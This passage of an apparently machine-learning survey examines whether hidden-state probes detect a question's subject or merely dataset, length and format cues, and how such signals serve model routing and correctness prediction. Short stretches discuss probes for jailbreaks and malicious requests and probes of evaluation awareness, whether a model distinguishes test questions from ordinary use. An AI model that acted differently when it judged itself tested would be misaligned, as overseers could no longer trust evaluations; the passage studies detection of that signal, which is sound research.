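| Text-only baseline | The probe does no better than simple word statistics | Cues to the source that the baseline misses |
| Removing or matching prompt length | The probe relies on length | Other differences in format |
| Random labels | The probe memorises, or test labels leak into training | Any real difference between the classes, including their source |
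| Untrained model | The architecture and the words are enough without training | Cues to the source that training makes easier to read |
| Unseen source | The probe relies on quirks of the training sources | Cues that all the sources share |

### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline is a classifier that uses the input text, or simple statistics of it, but not the studied model's activations. It is usually logistic regression on TF-IDF weights. A word's TF-IDF weight rises with its frequency in the text and falls with the number of other texts that contain it, so "plaintiff" gets a high weight and "the" a low one. Kazei counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the majority class and the best classifier based on the prompt. Kazei's simpler text classifiers use features such as the question's length, its number of commas and whether it mentions a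 year.

How well a baseline using only word patterns performs depends on the property. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 from such baselines for toxic messages and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), both of which have distinctive vocabulary. Sentiment was harder, because word counts don't capture the meaning of phrases like "not bad". Subject is probably closer to toxicity, with vocabulary that makes it easier to detect from words alone.

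Comparing a probe only with chance can make a model's layers look far more useful than they are. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe sorted descriptions into ten emotions with 63.6 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. But a classifier using TF-IDF features reached 54.6 percent, and a probe on the token embeddings, before any layer had run, reached 54.5 percent. The layers therefore added only about nine of the 54 points by which the probe beat chance.

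Text baselines can also do little better than guessing. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) predicted whether Gemma 3 27B would accept its own answer to a trivia question when asked to check it, whether it would change the answer, and whether the new answer would be right. Their text baseline used 100 TF-IDF weights for the question, 100 for the answer, and the length of each. Its AUROCs were 0.564, 0.564 and 0.585, while a probe had an AUROC of 0.986 on the first prediction.

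That is good evidence that the probe wasn't relying on simple word cues, but a subject probe still might. The words of a trivia question are little help in predicting whether a model will stand by its answer, whereas "plaintiff" is a strong sign that a question concerns law. A list of 100 words would also miss most legal and medical terms, so it would be too weak a baseline for a subject probe.

The comparison between a probe and TF-IDF also depends on the amount of training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, TF-IDF detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,082. A probe that beats TF-IDF with 500 examples may have a smaller lead, or none, with 5,000. If labels are expensive, the probe's advantage at 500 is still useful.

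When an activation probe outperforms TF-IDF, the gap shows that TF-IDF misses information that a better text classifier might find. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that TF-IDF's AUROC was 0.01 to 0.03 below the activation probe's for Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 below for Llama. The paper suggests that the activations contain structure "not recoverable from text alone", but hidden states can't contain more information than the full text the model processed.

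One stronger baseline uses a sentence embedding from a separate language model. In *Structured but Silent*, a classifier on sentence embeddings identified the capabilities a query needs 84.1 percent of the time, about ten points below the hidden-state probe and slightly below the best word-and-character classifier. A sentence embedding can reflect more than vocabulary, so a probe that only ties with it may still use more than vocabulary too. But if they tie, an operator could use the embedding instead of the probe.

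Clustering sentence embeddings can sort prompts by domain without any labels. In *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took 1,200 prompts from each of five domains (business, medicine, coding, finance and creative writing) and clustered their embeddings with k-means. The clusters had a purity of 0.92, meaning that 92 percent of the prompts belonged to the most common domain in their cluster.

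A hidden-state probe with 92 percent accuracy on these prompts would therefore be unremarkable. The embeddings may not have captured the domain either, because each domain came from a single dataset. Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier on 63 grammatical features, such as the proportion of nouns, but not on the words themselves. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.902, probably in part because the datasets differ in writing style and layout.

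### Prompt length

A law question that tells a story can be 200 tokens long, while an algebra question may be one line, so a probe could use length to help identify the subject. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested for this cue in a probe that predicted, before Qwen3-4B-Instruct had written any code, whether the model would solve a programming task.

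There were 444 tasks, and each hidden state had 2,560 coordinates. For each coordinate j, Di Cicco used the training tasks to fit a straight line

hⱼ ≈ aⱼ + bⱼL

where L is the number of tokens in the prompt. Di Cicco then subtracted the line's prediction from the training and test states, and repeated the whole procedure on 50 random splits. The probe's average AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.842. A classifier that saw only the prompt length got 0.657.

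This subtraction removes only linear effects, so a coordinate that grew with the square of L would still carry some information about length. But Di Cicco also tried three more flexible classifiers on length alone, and none scored above 0.657, so length by itself can't explain the remaining 0.842.

Residualisation is informative here because both solved and unsolved tasks can have long or short prompts. In the reasoning study, every dataset contained only one mode, so removing the source left no variation in mode. Subject is an intermediate case. If law questions are naturally longer, removing length will also remove some of what distinguishes them, so the probe's score afterwards will be a cautious estimate.

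Another option is to choose texts of similar length. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, wanted to compare benchmark questions with messages people sent to a chatbot. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the messages 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and sampled the same number of messages in each range, which gave 1,076 texts of each kind.

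### Random labels

Probes can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task, which keeps the inputs but replaces the labels with random ones. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. They defined

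selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe got 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's extra 0.1 points on the real task could easily come from its greater ability to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the network's selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

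Subject classification needs a different control task because each question appears only once. No classifier can predict a random label for a question it hasn't seen, so accuracy on the test set should be at chance when the subject labels are shuffled. A higher score would suggest a mistake, such as using the test labels to select coordinates.

This check doesn't detect confounds. Sahoo and colleagues ran 5,000 random shuffles, and their probe passed easily because the three datasets differ. For the same reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". A probe that relies on the number of answer options could also be highly selective.

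Shuffling the labels within each source is a better test for confounds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did something similar for the position a hidden state came from, because success rates differed between positions. It shuffled the success labels among states from the same position, which preserved the link between position and success but broke any others. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

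Suppose an operator has two exam collections of equal size. One is 80 percent law and 20 percent medicine, and the other is the reverse. A probe that recognises only the collection can get 80 percent of the subjects right, and it will still get about 80 percent if the operator shuffles the labels within each collection. If a probe gets 95 percent with the real labels and 80 percent with the shuffled ones, it must be using something besides the collection. This test would be useless on the reasoning datasets, because shuffling 250 identical labels changes nothing.

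Selectivity has critics as well. Pimentel and colleagues argue that Hewitt and Liang's control task is too unlike language, since the best model for it memorises each word's tag and guesses the most frequent tag for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights. The control score therefore depends partly on the activations, not only on how much the probe can memorise.

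### An untrained model

A probe can do well even on a model with random weights, as one did on the untrained GPT-2 in *Deep de Finetti*. The difference in probe performance between the trained and untrained models shows how much easier training made the property to decode.

Accuracy alone can hide how much a probe relies on recognising individual words. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was 96.6 percent accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent accurate on an untrained network that used ELMo's word vectors. But selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, so the probe on the untrained network probably relied more on recognising words.

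He, Shen and colleagues (2026) combine this control with two others in *Learning to Read Out*, which studies how the Pythia models develop during training. They probe the model before its first training step, and train separate probes on the prompt's tokens alone and on random numbers. The token probe shows whether surface features are enough for the classification, and the random-number probe shows whether a probe can appear to succeed on inputs unrelated to the text.

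Someone who only wants to sort questions can skip the untrained model, since comparing against a text-only baseline shows more directly whether the activations help. The untrained model matters more for claims about what the model has learned, but even then, a higher score after training could mean that the model has become better at distinguishing exam styles.

### Sources the probe has never seen

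The most direct way to tell whether a classifier has learned the subject or the dataset is to test it on a new dataset. Zhang and colleagues found a second collection for each of their five domains and tested their text classifiers on it. The table compares the macro-F1 from this test with the macro-F1 from ordinary cross-validation on both collections together. Guessing would score 0.20.

| Features | Cross-validation on both collections | Trained on the first, tested on the second |
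|---|---|---|
| Formatting only (8 features) | 0.677 | 0.329 |
| Grammar and formatting (55) | 0.913 | 0.525 |
| Grammar without formatting (47) | 0.893 | 0.605 |
| Sentence embedding (384) | 0.964 | 0.740 |

Removing the formatting features lowered the score slightly in cross-validation but raised it on new collections, as you would expect if formatting mainly identified the dataset. The embeddings transferred best, but their score still fell by 0.224.

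GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, assigned the new prompts to domains with a macro-F1 of 0.92 without any training on the first collections, so the new prompts can be classified. But part of the drop comes from a difference in what the labels cover. The first creative-writing collection contains story prompts from Reddit, while the second has a broader mix of writing tasks. The classifiers recognised only 10 to 26 percent of the second collection's creative prompts.

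Hidden-state probes can have the same problem. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for malicious requests were almost perfect on familiar datasets and much worse on new ones. *Latent Undertow* (2026) held out each of 29 datasets in turn and trained probes on the other 28. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, compared with 0.01 across the folds of ordinary cross-validation. Testing on one new dataset is therefore not enough, because the result depends heavily on which one you pick.

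The text-only baseline should be tested on the same data as the probe. The forum post *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content* describes an experiment on identifying the style of reasoning behind a model's output. A text-only TF-IDF baseline came within two points of a classifier that used internal features. When whole topics were missing from the training data, TF-IDF fell to 14 percent, while the internal features reached 78 percent. The experiment was small and used one 3-billion-parameter model, but it shows that a baseline that nearly matches the probe on familiar topics may do much worse than the probe on new ones.

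### Crossing subject with format

A two-by-two design can separate subject from format. Suppose an operator collects law and medical questions, each in multiple-choice and open form, but trains a probe only on multiple-choice law questions and open medical questions. A probe that relies on subject and one that relies on format will both classify all held-out questions of those two types correctly. They will differ only on open law questions and multiple-choice medical questions. The table shows the percentage of each type that each probe would label as law.

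| Questions | In the training data? | Probe that relies on subject | Probe that relies on format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, multiple choice | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| Medicine, open | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Medicine, multiple choice | No | 0 | 100 |
| Law, open | No | 100 | 0 |

A probe can rely on format even if the hidden state contains the subject. Suppose that, after scaling, one coordinate is 1 for law and −1 for medicine, while three others are 1 for multiple choice and −1 for open questions. If every law question in the training data is multiple choice and every medical question is open, all four coordinates agree, so a regularised probe gives them equal weight. A multiple-choice medical question then scores −1 + 3 = 2, and the probe labels it as law. If the training data instead contains all four combinations of subject and format in equal numbers, the format coordinates don't help to predict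 the subject, and their weights end up near zero.

Devbunova ran a similar experiment on whether a model's hidden states distinguish test questions from ordinary use. The usual probe, trained on benchmark questions and free-form chatbot messages, labelled 98.8 percent of the benchmark questions as tests. But when Devbunova had a language model rewrite the chatbot messages in benchmark formats, such as multiple choice, the probe labelled 94.5 percent of them as tests. It labelled none of the conversational test prompts as tests. Rewriting the messages in a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

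*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared earlier probes of this kind with classifiers based on prompt length and special tokens. Neither comparison would show whether a probe recognised multiple-choice questions by their layout.

When Devbunova trained a probe on all four types, it mislabelled only 7.2 percent of the rewritten messages and recognised all the conversational tests. Devbunova concludes that the probe had learned the difference between testing and ordinary use. But the conversational tests all came from MuTual, a dialogue dataset, and every message in the ordinary-use group came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The probe may have learned to recognise ShareGPT instead, since including both formats under each label doesn't prevent this if each label still has its own sources.

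Subject is easier to cross with format, because the operator can ask the same question in both multiple-choice and open form. Removing the options converts many multiple-choice questions into open ones, but not those like "which of the following is correct". Both versions of a question must stay in the same part of the split. The operator also needs at least two sources for each subject, so they can hold one out.

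Vocabulary is the hardest confound to remove, because legal terms are part of what makes a question legal. One option is to write questions with misleading words, as *Structured but Silent* did for its capability labels. One of its queries gives the number of cables listed in a report titled "Current Stock" and then asks for that number. The title suggests that the assistant must look up an inventory, but the answer is already in the query. A similar test for subject could use a medical question about a lawyer who develops symptoms during a trial.

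### What a subject classifier has to beat

A hidden-state probe's accuracy means little unless it beats both the majority class and the strongest text-only baseline by more than the margin of error, on sources absent from the training data. The text baseline should be trained on the same labelled examples as the probe and use word counts, length, formatting and a sentence embedding.

A probe that mainly detects vocabulary is good enough if future questions will resemble the training questions and mistakes do little harm, as when someone sorts an archive of exam papers. If the text is available, though, a text classifier may work just as well. Zhang and colleagues' grammatical features took 3.0 milliseconds per request on a CPU and their sentence embeddings took 5.7 milliseconds on a GPU, similar to the 5 milliseconds Xie and colleagues measured for a linear classifier on hidden states. The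 probe is more useful to someone who has only the saved hidden states, and that person will hardly care whether it detects legal words or a more abstract notion of law.

Vocabulary is a less reliable sign of subject when people describe their problems in everyday language. Someone whose neighbour's tree has fallen on their car may want legal advice without using any legal terms. An operator who expects such questions should label a few hundred and test both the probe and the text classifier on them, because results on exam questions won't show which is more accurate on everyday ones.

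## Using the subject signal to choose a model

A router has to choose a model for each query before any of the models has answered it. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, define the utility of having model m answer query x as

u(x, m) = r(x, m) − λ c(x, m)

Here r is the reward, which for an exam question is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the cost in dollars. The penalty λ sets how heavily cost counts against reward, so at λ = 10 a correct answer is worth ten cents.

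Suppose a large model costs 1 cent per question and a small one 0.1 cents. The large model gets 80 percent of law questions right and the small one 60 percent. On medical questions, the figures are 90 and 85 percent. At λ = 10, the large model's average utility on law is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, against 0.59 for the small model. On medicine, the small model has the higher utility, 0.84 against 0.80. If half the questions are about law and half about medicine, a router that picks the better model for each subject averages 0.77, compared with 0.75 for always using the large model.

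This works only because the large model's advantage is much bigger in law than in medicine. At λ = 0, the large model is the better choice for both subjects, so even a perfect subject classifier would be useless for routing.

### Whether subject is worth knowing

The type of task seems to matter more than the subject. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 14 models 294 questions covering seven types of task, such as maths, coding and general knowledge, in three languages. Lee asked each model every question twice and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right both times. The best single model got 245 right for $7.69, and it missed 29 questions that at least one other model could answer.

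Just choosing the best model for each task type gained 21 of those 29. Seven of the other eight were coding questions, so sorting the 42 general-knowledge questions by subject could have gained at most one more. The fixed table of models that Lee adopted got 262 questions right for $3.33.

These results probably overstate how well the table works, because Lee built and scored it on the same questions. Each task type also came from a single dataset, and 5.37 percent of the individual scores changed when Lee reran the same models on the same questions.

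Torti and colleagues had far more data, from RouterBench and SPROUT. RouterBench contains 34,771 prompts from seven datasets, including MMLU and GSM8K, with the recorded score and cost of 11 models on each prompt. SPROUT contains 43,887 prompts from six datasets and covers 13 models. Torti and colleagues call each source dataset a family. They average utility over 13 values of λ.

The simplest router tested picks the model that did best on the query's family. On RouterBench it scored 0.7212, compared with 0.6994 for the best single model. Splitting the families further, mainly by dividing MMLU into its 57 subjects, raised the score only to 0.7229. On SPROUT, finer labels raised the score from 0.8097 to 0.8122.

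They also trained a linear classifier to predict these finer labels from text embeddings, which are vectors from a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. The classifier labeled 93.85 percent of RouterBench prompts correctly. Nearly all its errors must be confusions between MMLU subjects, because a similar classifier almost never mistook one dataset for another. MMLU supplies about 40 percent of the prompts, which implies an accuracy of about 85 percent on its 57 subjects.

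This accuracy is a useful baseline for any hidden-state probe on MMLU, although it would be less informative if RouterBench's prompts name the subject, as MMLU's original prompts did. Greater accuracy would hardly help routing, because using the predicted subject labels instead of the true ones lowered utility by less than 0.0006.

Knowing a question's subject also isn't enough to tell whether a model will get it wrong. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routers on five benchmarks with an oracle, an imaginary router that always picks a model with the right answer if there is one. The best router on each benchmark trailed the oracle by 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points, and the gap remained large within single domains such as maths. They concluded that routers mostly learn which models are better on average. On their own nine-model benchmark, the 14 percent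 of queries that at most three models could answer accounted for 65 percent of the gap.

Lee's finding that task type explains most of the gap between the best single model and the oracle seems hard to reconcile with Torti and colleagues' results. On RouterBench at λ = 0, their family lookup scored 0.7925, the best single model 0.7922 and the oracle 0.9194, so knowing the dataset closed less than 1 percent of the gap. On SPROUT it closed about 13 percent. Lee used more varied tasks and different models, which may explain part of the disagreement. Torti and colleagues scored their lookup on new questions, so their figures are a better guide to what an operator could expect.

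### Datasets the router has never seen

Family lookup requires knowing which dataset a query came from, but a user's question doesn't come from any of them. Torti and colleagues therefore tested routers in two ways. In the easier test, 70 percent of each family was available for training and the rest was used for testing. In the harder one, they trained on all families but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every family.

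Their main router finds the 100 training queries whose vectors are most similar to the new query's, averages each model's reward and cost on them, and picks the model with the highest estimated utility. For the vectors, they compared text embeddings from GTE-Qwen2-7B-instruct with the last token's hidden state after layer 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model.

| Router | RouterBench, familiar families | RouterBench, unseen families | SPROUT, familiar families | SPROUT, unseen families |
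|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6994 | 0.6618 | 0.7868 | 0.7575 |
| Family lookup | 0.7212 | – | 0.8097 | – |
| 100 neighbours, text embedding | 0.7282 | 0.6615 | 0.8187 | 0.7529 |
| 100 neighbours, hidden state | 0.7352 | 0.7007 | 0.8206 | 0.7731 |
| Family Adaptation, text embedding | 0.7211 | 0.7006 | 0.8093 | 0.7603 |
| Family Adaptation, hidden state | 0.7217 | 0.7157 | 0.8096 | 0.7767 |

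On familiar families, the text-embedding router did only slightly better than family lookup. The router averages over a query's neighbours, and 95.5 percent of these on RouterBench and 97.3 percent on SPROUT came from the query's own family. Averaging over them is therefore almost the same as looking up the family.

When a query's family was missing from training, the text-embedding router did no better than the best single model. Most of the query's neighbours came from one other family, which often predicted the models' performance poorly. For GSM8K's maths word problems, the text-embedding neighbours were mainly MMLU questions, while the hidden-state neighbours came mainly from MBPP, a set of programming tasks, and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests.

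That change produced most of the improvement on RouterBench. Utility on GSM8K, which makes up about a fifth of the benchmark, rose from 0.4125 to 0.5723, accounting for roughly 88 percent of the overall gain. Utility on MMLU rose by only 0.0034.

The improvement also depends on giving weight to cost. At λ = 0, where cost is ignored, no router beat the best single model on unseen families. On SPROUT, the hidden-state neighbour router scored 0.8243 and the best single model scored 0.8445. An operator who wants the most correct answers on unfamiliar questions, whatever the price, would do better with the strongest single model.

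Torti and colleagues chose layer 21 after looking at some RouterBench results, but this doesn't explain the gain, because with the neighbour router every layer from 15 to 28 did better than the text embedding on both benchmarks. They tested only one hidden-state model against one main text encoder, so other pairs might compare differently.

### Answer format helps here

Hidden states mostly matched queries by answer format, either multiple choice or free-form. On RouterBench, 99.9 percent of an unseen query's neighbours had the same format as the query when hidden states were used, compared with 76.4 percent for text embeddings. On SPROUT, the shares were 90.2 and 58.9 percent, respectively.

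A question's format affects the cost of answering it, so format is useful for routing even though it interferes with probes meant to detect subject. A model can answer a multiple-choice question with one letter, while a maths problem may need a page of working. When Torti and colleagues replaced only the text router's cost estimates with ones from hidden states, its RouterBench score rose from 0.6615 to 0.6965. When they replaced only the reward estimates, the score rose to 0.6754.

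Restricting the text router to neighbours with the same format as the query closed about 92 percent of its gap to the hidden-state router on RouterBench, giving it a score of 0.6974. An operator who can recognise multiple-choice questions from their layout could therefore get most of the hidden states' benefit without using them. On SPROUT, the same restriction closed only 27 percent of the gap, and most of the hidden states' advantage came from better reward estimates.

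### Family Adaptation

Torti and colleagues also proposed a router that doesn't depend on individual neighbours. Family Adaptation works as follows:

1. Compute each model's average reward and cost on each training family.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict a query's family from its vector.
3. For a new query, use the classifier's probabilities as weights on the families.
4. Add up each model's weighted utilities and choose the model with the highest total.

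In symbols, the estimated utility of model m is

û(x, m) = Σ p(f | x) (r̄(f, m) − λ c̄(f, m))

where the sum runs over the training families f, and r̄ and c̄ are the averages from step 1.

Suppose a physics problem comes from a dataset that wasn't in the training data, and the classifier gives it a 70 percent probability of being a maths problem and 30 percent of being an exam question. At the chosen λ, the large model has a utility of 0.40 on maths problems and 0.75 on exam questions, while the small model has 0.55 and 0.69. The large model's estimated utility is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.505 and the small model's is 0.592, so the question goes to the small model.

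When the true family isn't one of the classifier's options, the probabilities can't be correct in the usual sense, but they serve as a measure of how closely the input resembles each familiar family. On familiar families, the classifier is nearly always confident and right, so Family Adaptation scores almost exactly the same as family lookup.

On unseen RouterBench families, Family Adaptation with text embeddings scored 0.7006, almost the same as the neighbour router with hidden states. Changing the routing rule helped about as much as changing the vectors. Making both changes gave 0.7157, the highest score in the table for these families. On SPROUT, changing the vectors helped more than changing the routing rule.

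With hidden states, the classifier in step 2 is a linear probe for the source dataset. Recognising the source is a failure in a probe meant to identify the subject, but it is necessary for routing.

### Predicting which models will be right

A router can also skip subject and family and predict directly whether each model will answer correctly. Varshney, Surla and colleagues at NVIDIA built such a router in *LLM Router* (2026). An encoder model processes the question, and a small network uses the encoder's hidden states to predict whether other models will get it right. Those models can be closed ones such as GPT-5, because the router doesn't use their activations.

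For each candidate model, the router takes the encoder's last-token state from one layer in its upper half and reduces it with PCA. To choose the layer, Varshney and colleagues measured how well the states separate questions the candidate got right from those it got wrong:

J = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (tr Σ₀ + tr Σ₁)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average states for right and wrong answers, and the denominator measures how spread out the two groups are. The router joins the reduced vectors and passes them to a network with one output per candidate. The researchers trained ten copies of this network and averaged the five that did best on validation data.

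Their largest gains came from a pool of 11 strong models, where the best single model got 65.4 percent of questions right and the oracle 89.3 percent. Their router reached 76.3 percent, closing 45.6 percent of the gap, while the best text-based router they report closed 34.8 percent. With 20 small models, their router gained 4.2 points over the best single model and the text-based router gained 2.7. With nine models of mixed size, the gains were 1.2 and 1.1 points. The difference in accuracy between the two routers was statistically significant only in the pool of 11.

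Varshney and colleagues also report that the router cost 74.3 percent less than the most expensive model in the pool. When set to maximise accuracy, it cost 50.9 percent less than the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The encoder doesn't have to be one of the candidate models. In the mixed pool, Qwen3.5-122B's hidden states predicted GPT-OSS-120B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.804 for GPT-OSS-120B's own hidden states. This suggests that the states reflect how hard a question is for models in general, as well as the weaknesses of one model.

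The predictions carried over well between subjects. Varshney and colleagues trained the router on science and maths questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and tested it on humanities and social sciences. It got 88.15 percent right, compared with 88.90 percent after training on all the data. They call this the smallest drop among the routers, but their table shows smaller drops for two text-based routers, which were less accurate overall.

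Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, fell from 44.3 to 32.9 percent when the benchmark was left out of the training data. Torti and colleagues tested an adapted version of the same network on unseen families, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the encoder. It scored lower than Family Adaptation on RouterBench (0.6949 versus 0.7157) but higher on SPROUT (0.7829 versus 0.7767).

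### Paying for a forward pass only to route

All of these hidden states had to be computed separately from the answer. Torti and colleagues ran three quarters of a 7-billion-parameter model on every query to choose another model to answer it. The text encoder in their comparison was about as large, so the comparison is fair, but an operator might be able to use a much smaller one. Lu and colleagues tried six text encoders of very different sizes, and the choice changed a router's accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

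Whether the extra pass is worthwhile depends mainly on the length of the answer. In Varshney and colleagues' main test, the encoder added $0.0002 to an average cost of $0.027 per query, or 0.76 percent. Routing took 510 milliseconds, compared with 159 for a text embedding, but the chosen models took more than a minute on average to answer. If an answer took two seconds, routing would add about 25 percent to the wait.

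For a 100-token exam question with a one-letter answer, running 21 layers of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 525 billion multiplications. Routing the question would therefore take about two thirds as much computation as having an 8-billion-parameter model answer it.

Reusing a pass takes less computation if the operator already starts every question on a small model. The operator can run a probe at the end of prefill to choose whether the small model continues or a larger one takes over. If the small model answers 70 percent of the questions, its prefill is wasted on only the other 30 percent, whereas a separate encoder adds a pass to every question. The Microsoft router described earlier could save computation this way whenever a question stayed with the original Phi-3-mini.

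The drawback is that the operator has to use the small model's hidden states, even if another model's states would predict correctness better. The operator can also score several candidates from one pass. *CERA-MoA* (Jiang, He and Fang, 2026) uses middle-layer states from a single frozen model to score every agent in a group before any of them starts generating a response.

Saved hidden states can help train a router for later questions, though they come too late to route the question that produced them. The operator would still need to know how well the other models answer the same questions. RouterBench collected this information by recording 11 answers to each of 34,771 prompts, or about 382,000 answers in all.

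## When subject drives a classifier meant for something else

An input's subject can also confound probes trained to predict something else, such as whether a model will answer a question correctly, how hard the question is, or which tasks the model tends to choose. All of these vary between subjects, so a probe can score well by detecting the subject alone.

### How a subject score reaches 0.775

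Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 medical questions correctly but only 40 of 100 law questions. A probe gives every medical question a score of 1 and every law question a score of 0. AUROC compares each correctly answered question with each wrongly answered one, which makes 130 × 70 = 9,100 pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the correctly answered question has the higher score, and as 0.5 if the scores are tied.

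| Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Law | 90 × 60 = 5,400 | 5,400 |
| Medicine | Medicine | 90 × 10 = 900 | 450 |
| Law | Law | 40 × 60 = 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Law | Medicine | 40 × 10 = 400 | 0 |

The AUROC is 7,050 / 9,100, or 0.775. Within either subject, every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. A hospital that used this probe to find doubtful answers among medical questions would do no better than picking them at random.

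For two subjects of equal size, with accuracies a and b (a being the higher), the same calculation gives

AUROC = 1/2 + (a − b) / (2(a + b)(2 − a − b))

With accuracies of 90 and 80 percent, the subject is worth much less, and the AUROC is 0.60.

The overall AUROC also rises little when the probe gets better at classifying questions within each subject. If the probe still ranked all medical questions above all law questions but reached an AUROC of 0.60 within each subject, its overall AUROC would rise only from 0.775 to 0.811.

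### What subject is worth on MMLU

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) lists Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on all 57 MMLU subjects, which ranges from 33 percent in college mathematics to 90 percent in marketing. If every subject had the same number of questions, scoring each question by its subject's accuracy would predict whether the model answers correctly with an AUROC of about 0.70. AUROC is computed over pairs of one correctly and one incorrectly answered question, and fewer than 2 percent of these pairs would come from the same subject. A correctness probe that reached 0.70 on such a mixture might therefore have learned only which subjects the model is good at.

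For their own probes, Haller and colleagues joined each question to one of its candidate answers and trained a small neural network to tell true combinations from false ones. A question's subject doesn't help predict this label as long as true and false combinations are equally common in every subject. The probe's AUROC still varied widely by subject, from 0.52 in college mathematics to 0.91 in marketing. It tended to be higher in subjects where the model was more accurate, so an error detector built this way would be least reliable where the model makes the most errors. In professional law, where the model got half the questions right, the AUROC was 0.68.

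Haller and colleagues then altered the text without changing what was being asked, for example by adding typos, translating it or inverting the word order. True and false statements became harder to separate, even when they retrained the probes on the altered text. Separation deteriorated much faster for high-school world history than for virology, and they take such differences to mean that models learn some topics more robustly than others.

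That comparison is shaky because virology started at 0.59 and had little room to fall. Haller and colleagues left a small Llama model out of another comparison for the same reason. The world history statements were also about eleven times as long as the virology ones, and performance generally deteriorated faster on topics with very long statements.

### From trivia to cities and mathematics

A correctness probe that relies on subject should fail on a dataset where every question has the same subject. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues ran several such tests in *No Answer Needed* (2025), although they wanted to find out whether one direction in the activations predicts correctness across datasets.

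They used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each question they saved the hidden state at the last token, before the model wrote anything, and then checked the model's answer. Their probe needs no optimiser. It averages the states for correctly answered questions (μ₁) and for wrongly answered ones (μ₀), and scores a new state h by its position along the line between them:

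score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where w = μ₁ − μ₀ and μ = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2

They chose each model's layer using 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large set of general trivia, and trained the probe on other TriviaQA questions. As a baseline, they trained a logistic regression on text embeddings of the same questions. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

| Test questions | Hidden-state probe | Text classifier |
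|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

The result on cities is the best evidence against the objection that the classifier only detects subject. Every question in that set asks which country a city is in, so a classifier that used subject alone would score 0.5. The trivia result is much less informative, because trivia covers many subjects and the paper doesn't report how well subject alone would do.

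The probe could still be relying on something narrower than subject, such as how well known the city or person is. For Mistral 7B, the correct birth years that scored highest were Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's, while "I don't know" answers clustered at the low end. Familiarity helps predict errors, but a probe that relies on it would miss errors about familiar things. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, found that some hallucinations produce hidden states that largely overlap with those of factual answers, while others produce states that form distinct clusters. They conclude that the states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the answer is true.

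Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also argue that the activations contain information about correctness that the text embeddings lack, but the table doesn't establish this. On trivia, where both classifiers were trained, the text classifier did better for five of the six models. It transferred badly to cities, but there is no reason to expect a classifier trained on trivia to predict which cities a model tends to get wrong. A fair comparison would use a text classifier trained on cities.

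The probe also did worse than other methods in some comparisons on new datasets. The text classifier beat it on Olympic medal questions for Qwen 2.5 7B (0.622 against 0.586). On arithmetic, asking Llama 3.3 70B for its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the probe.

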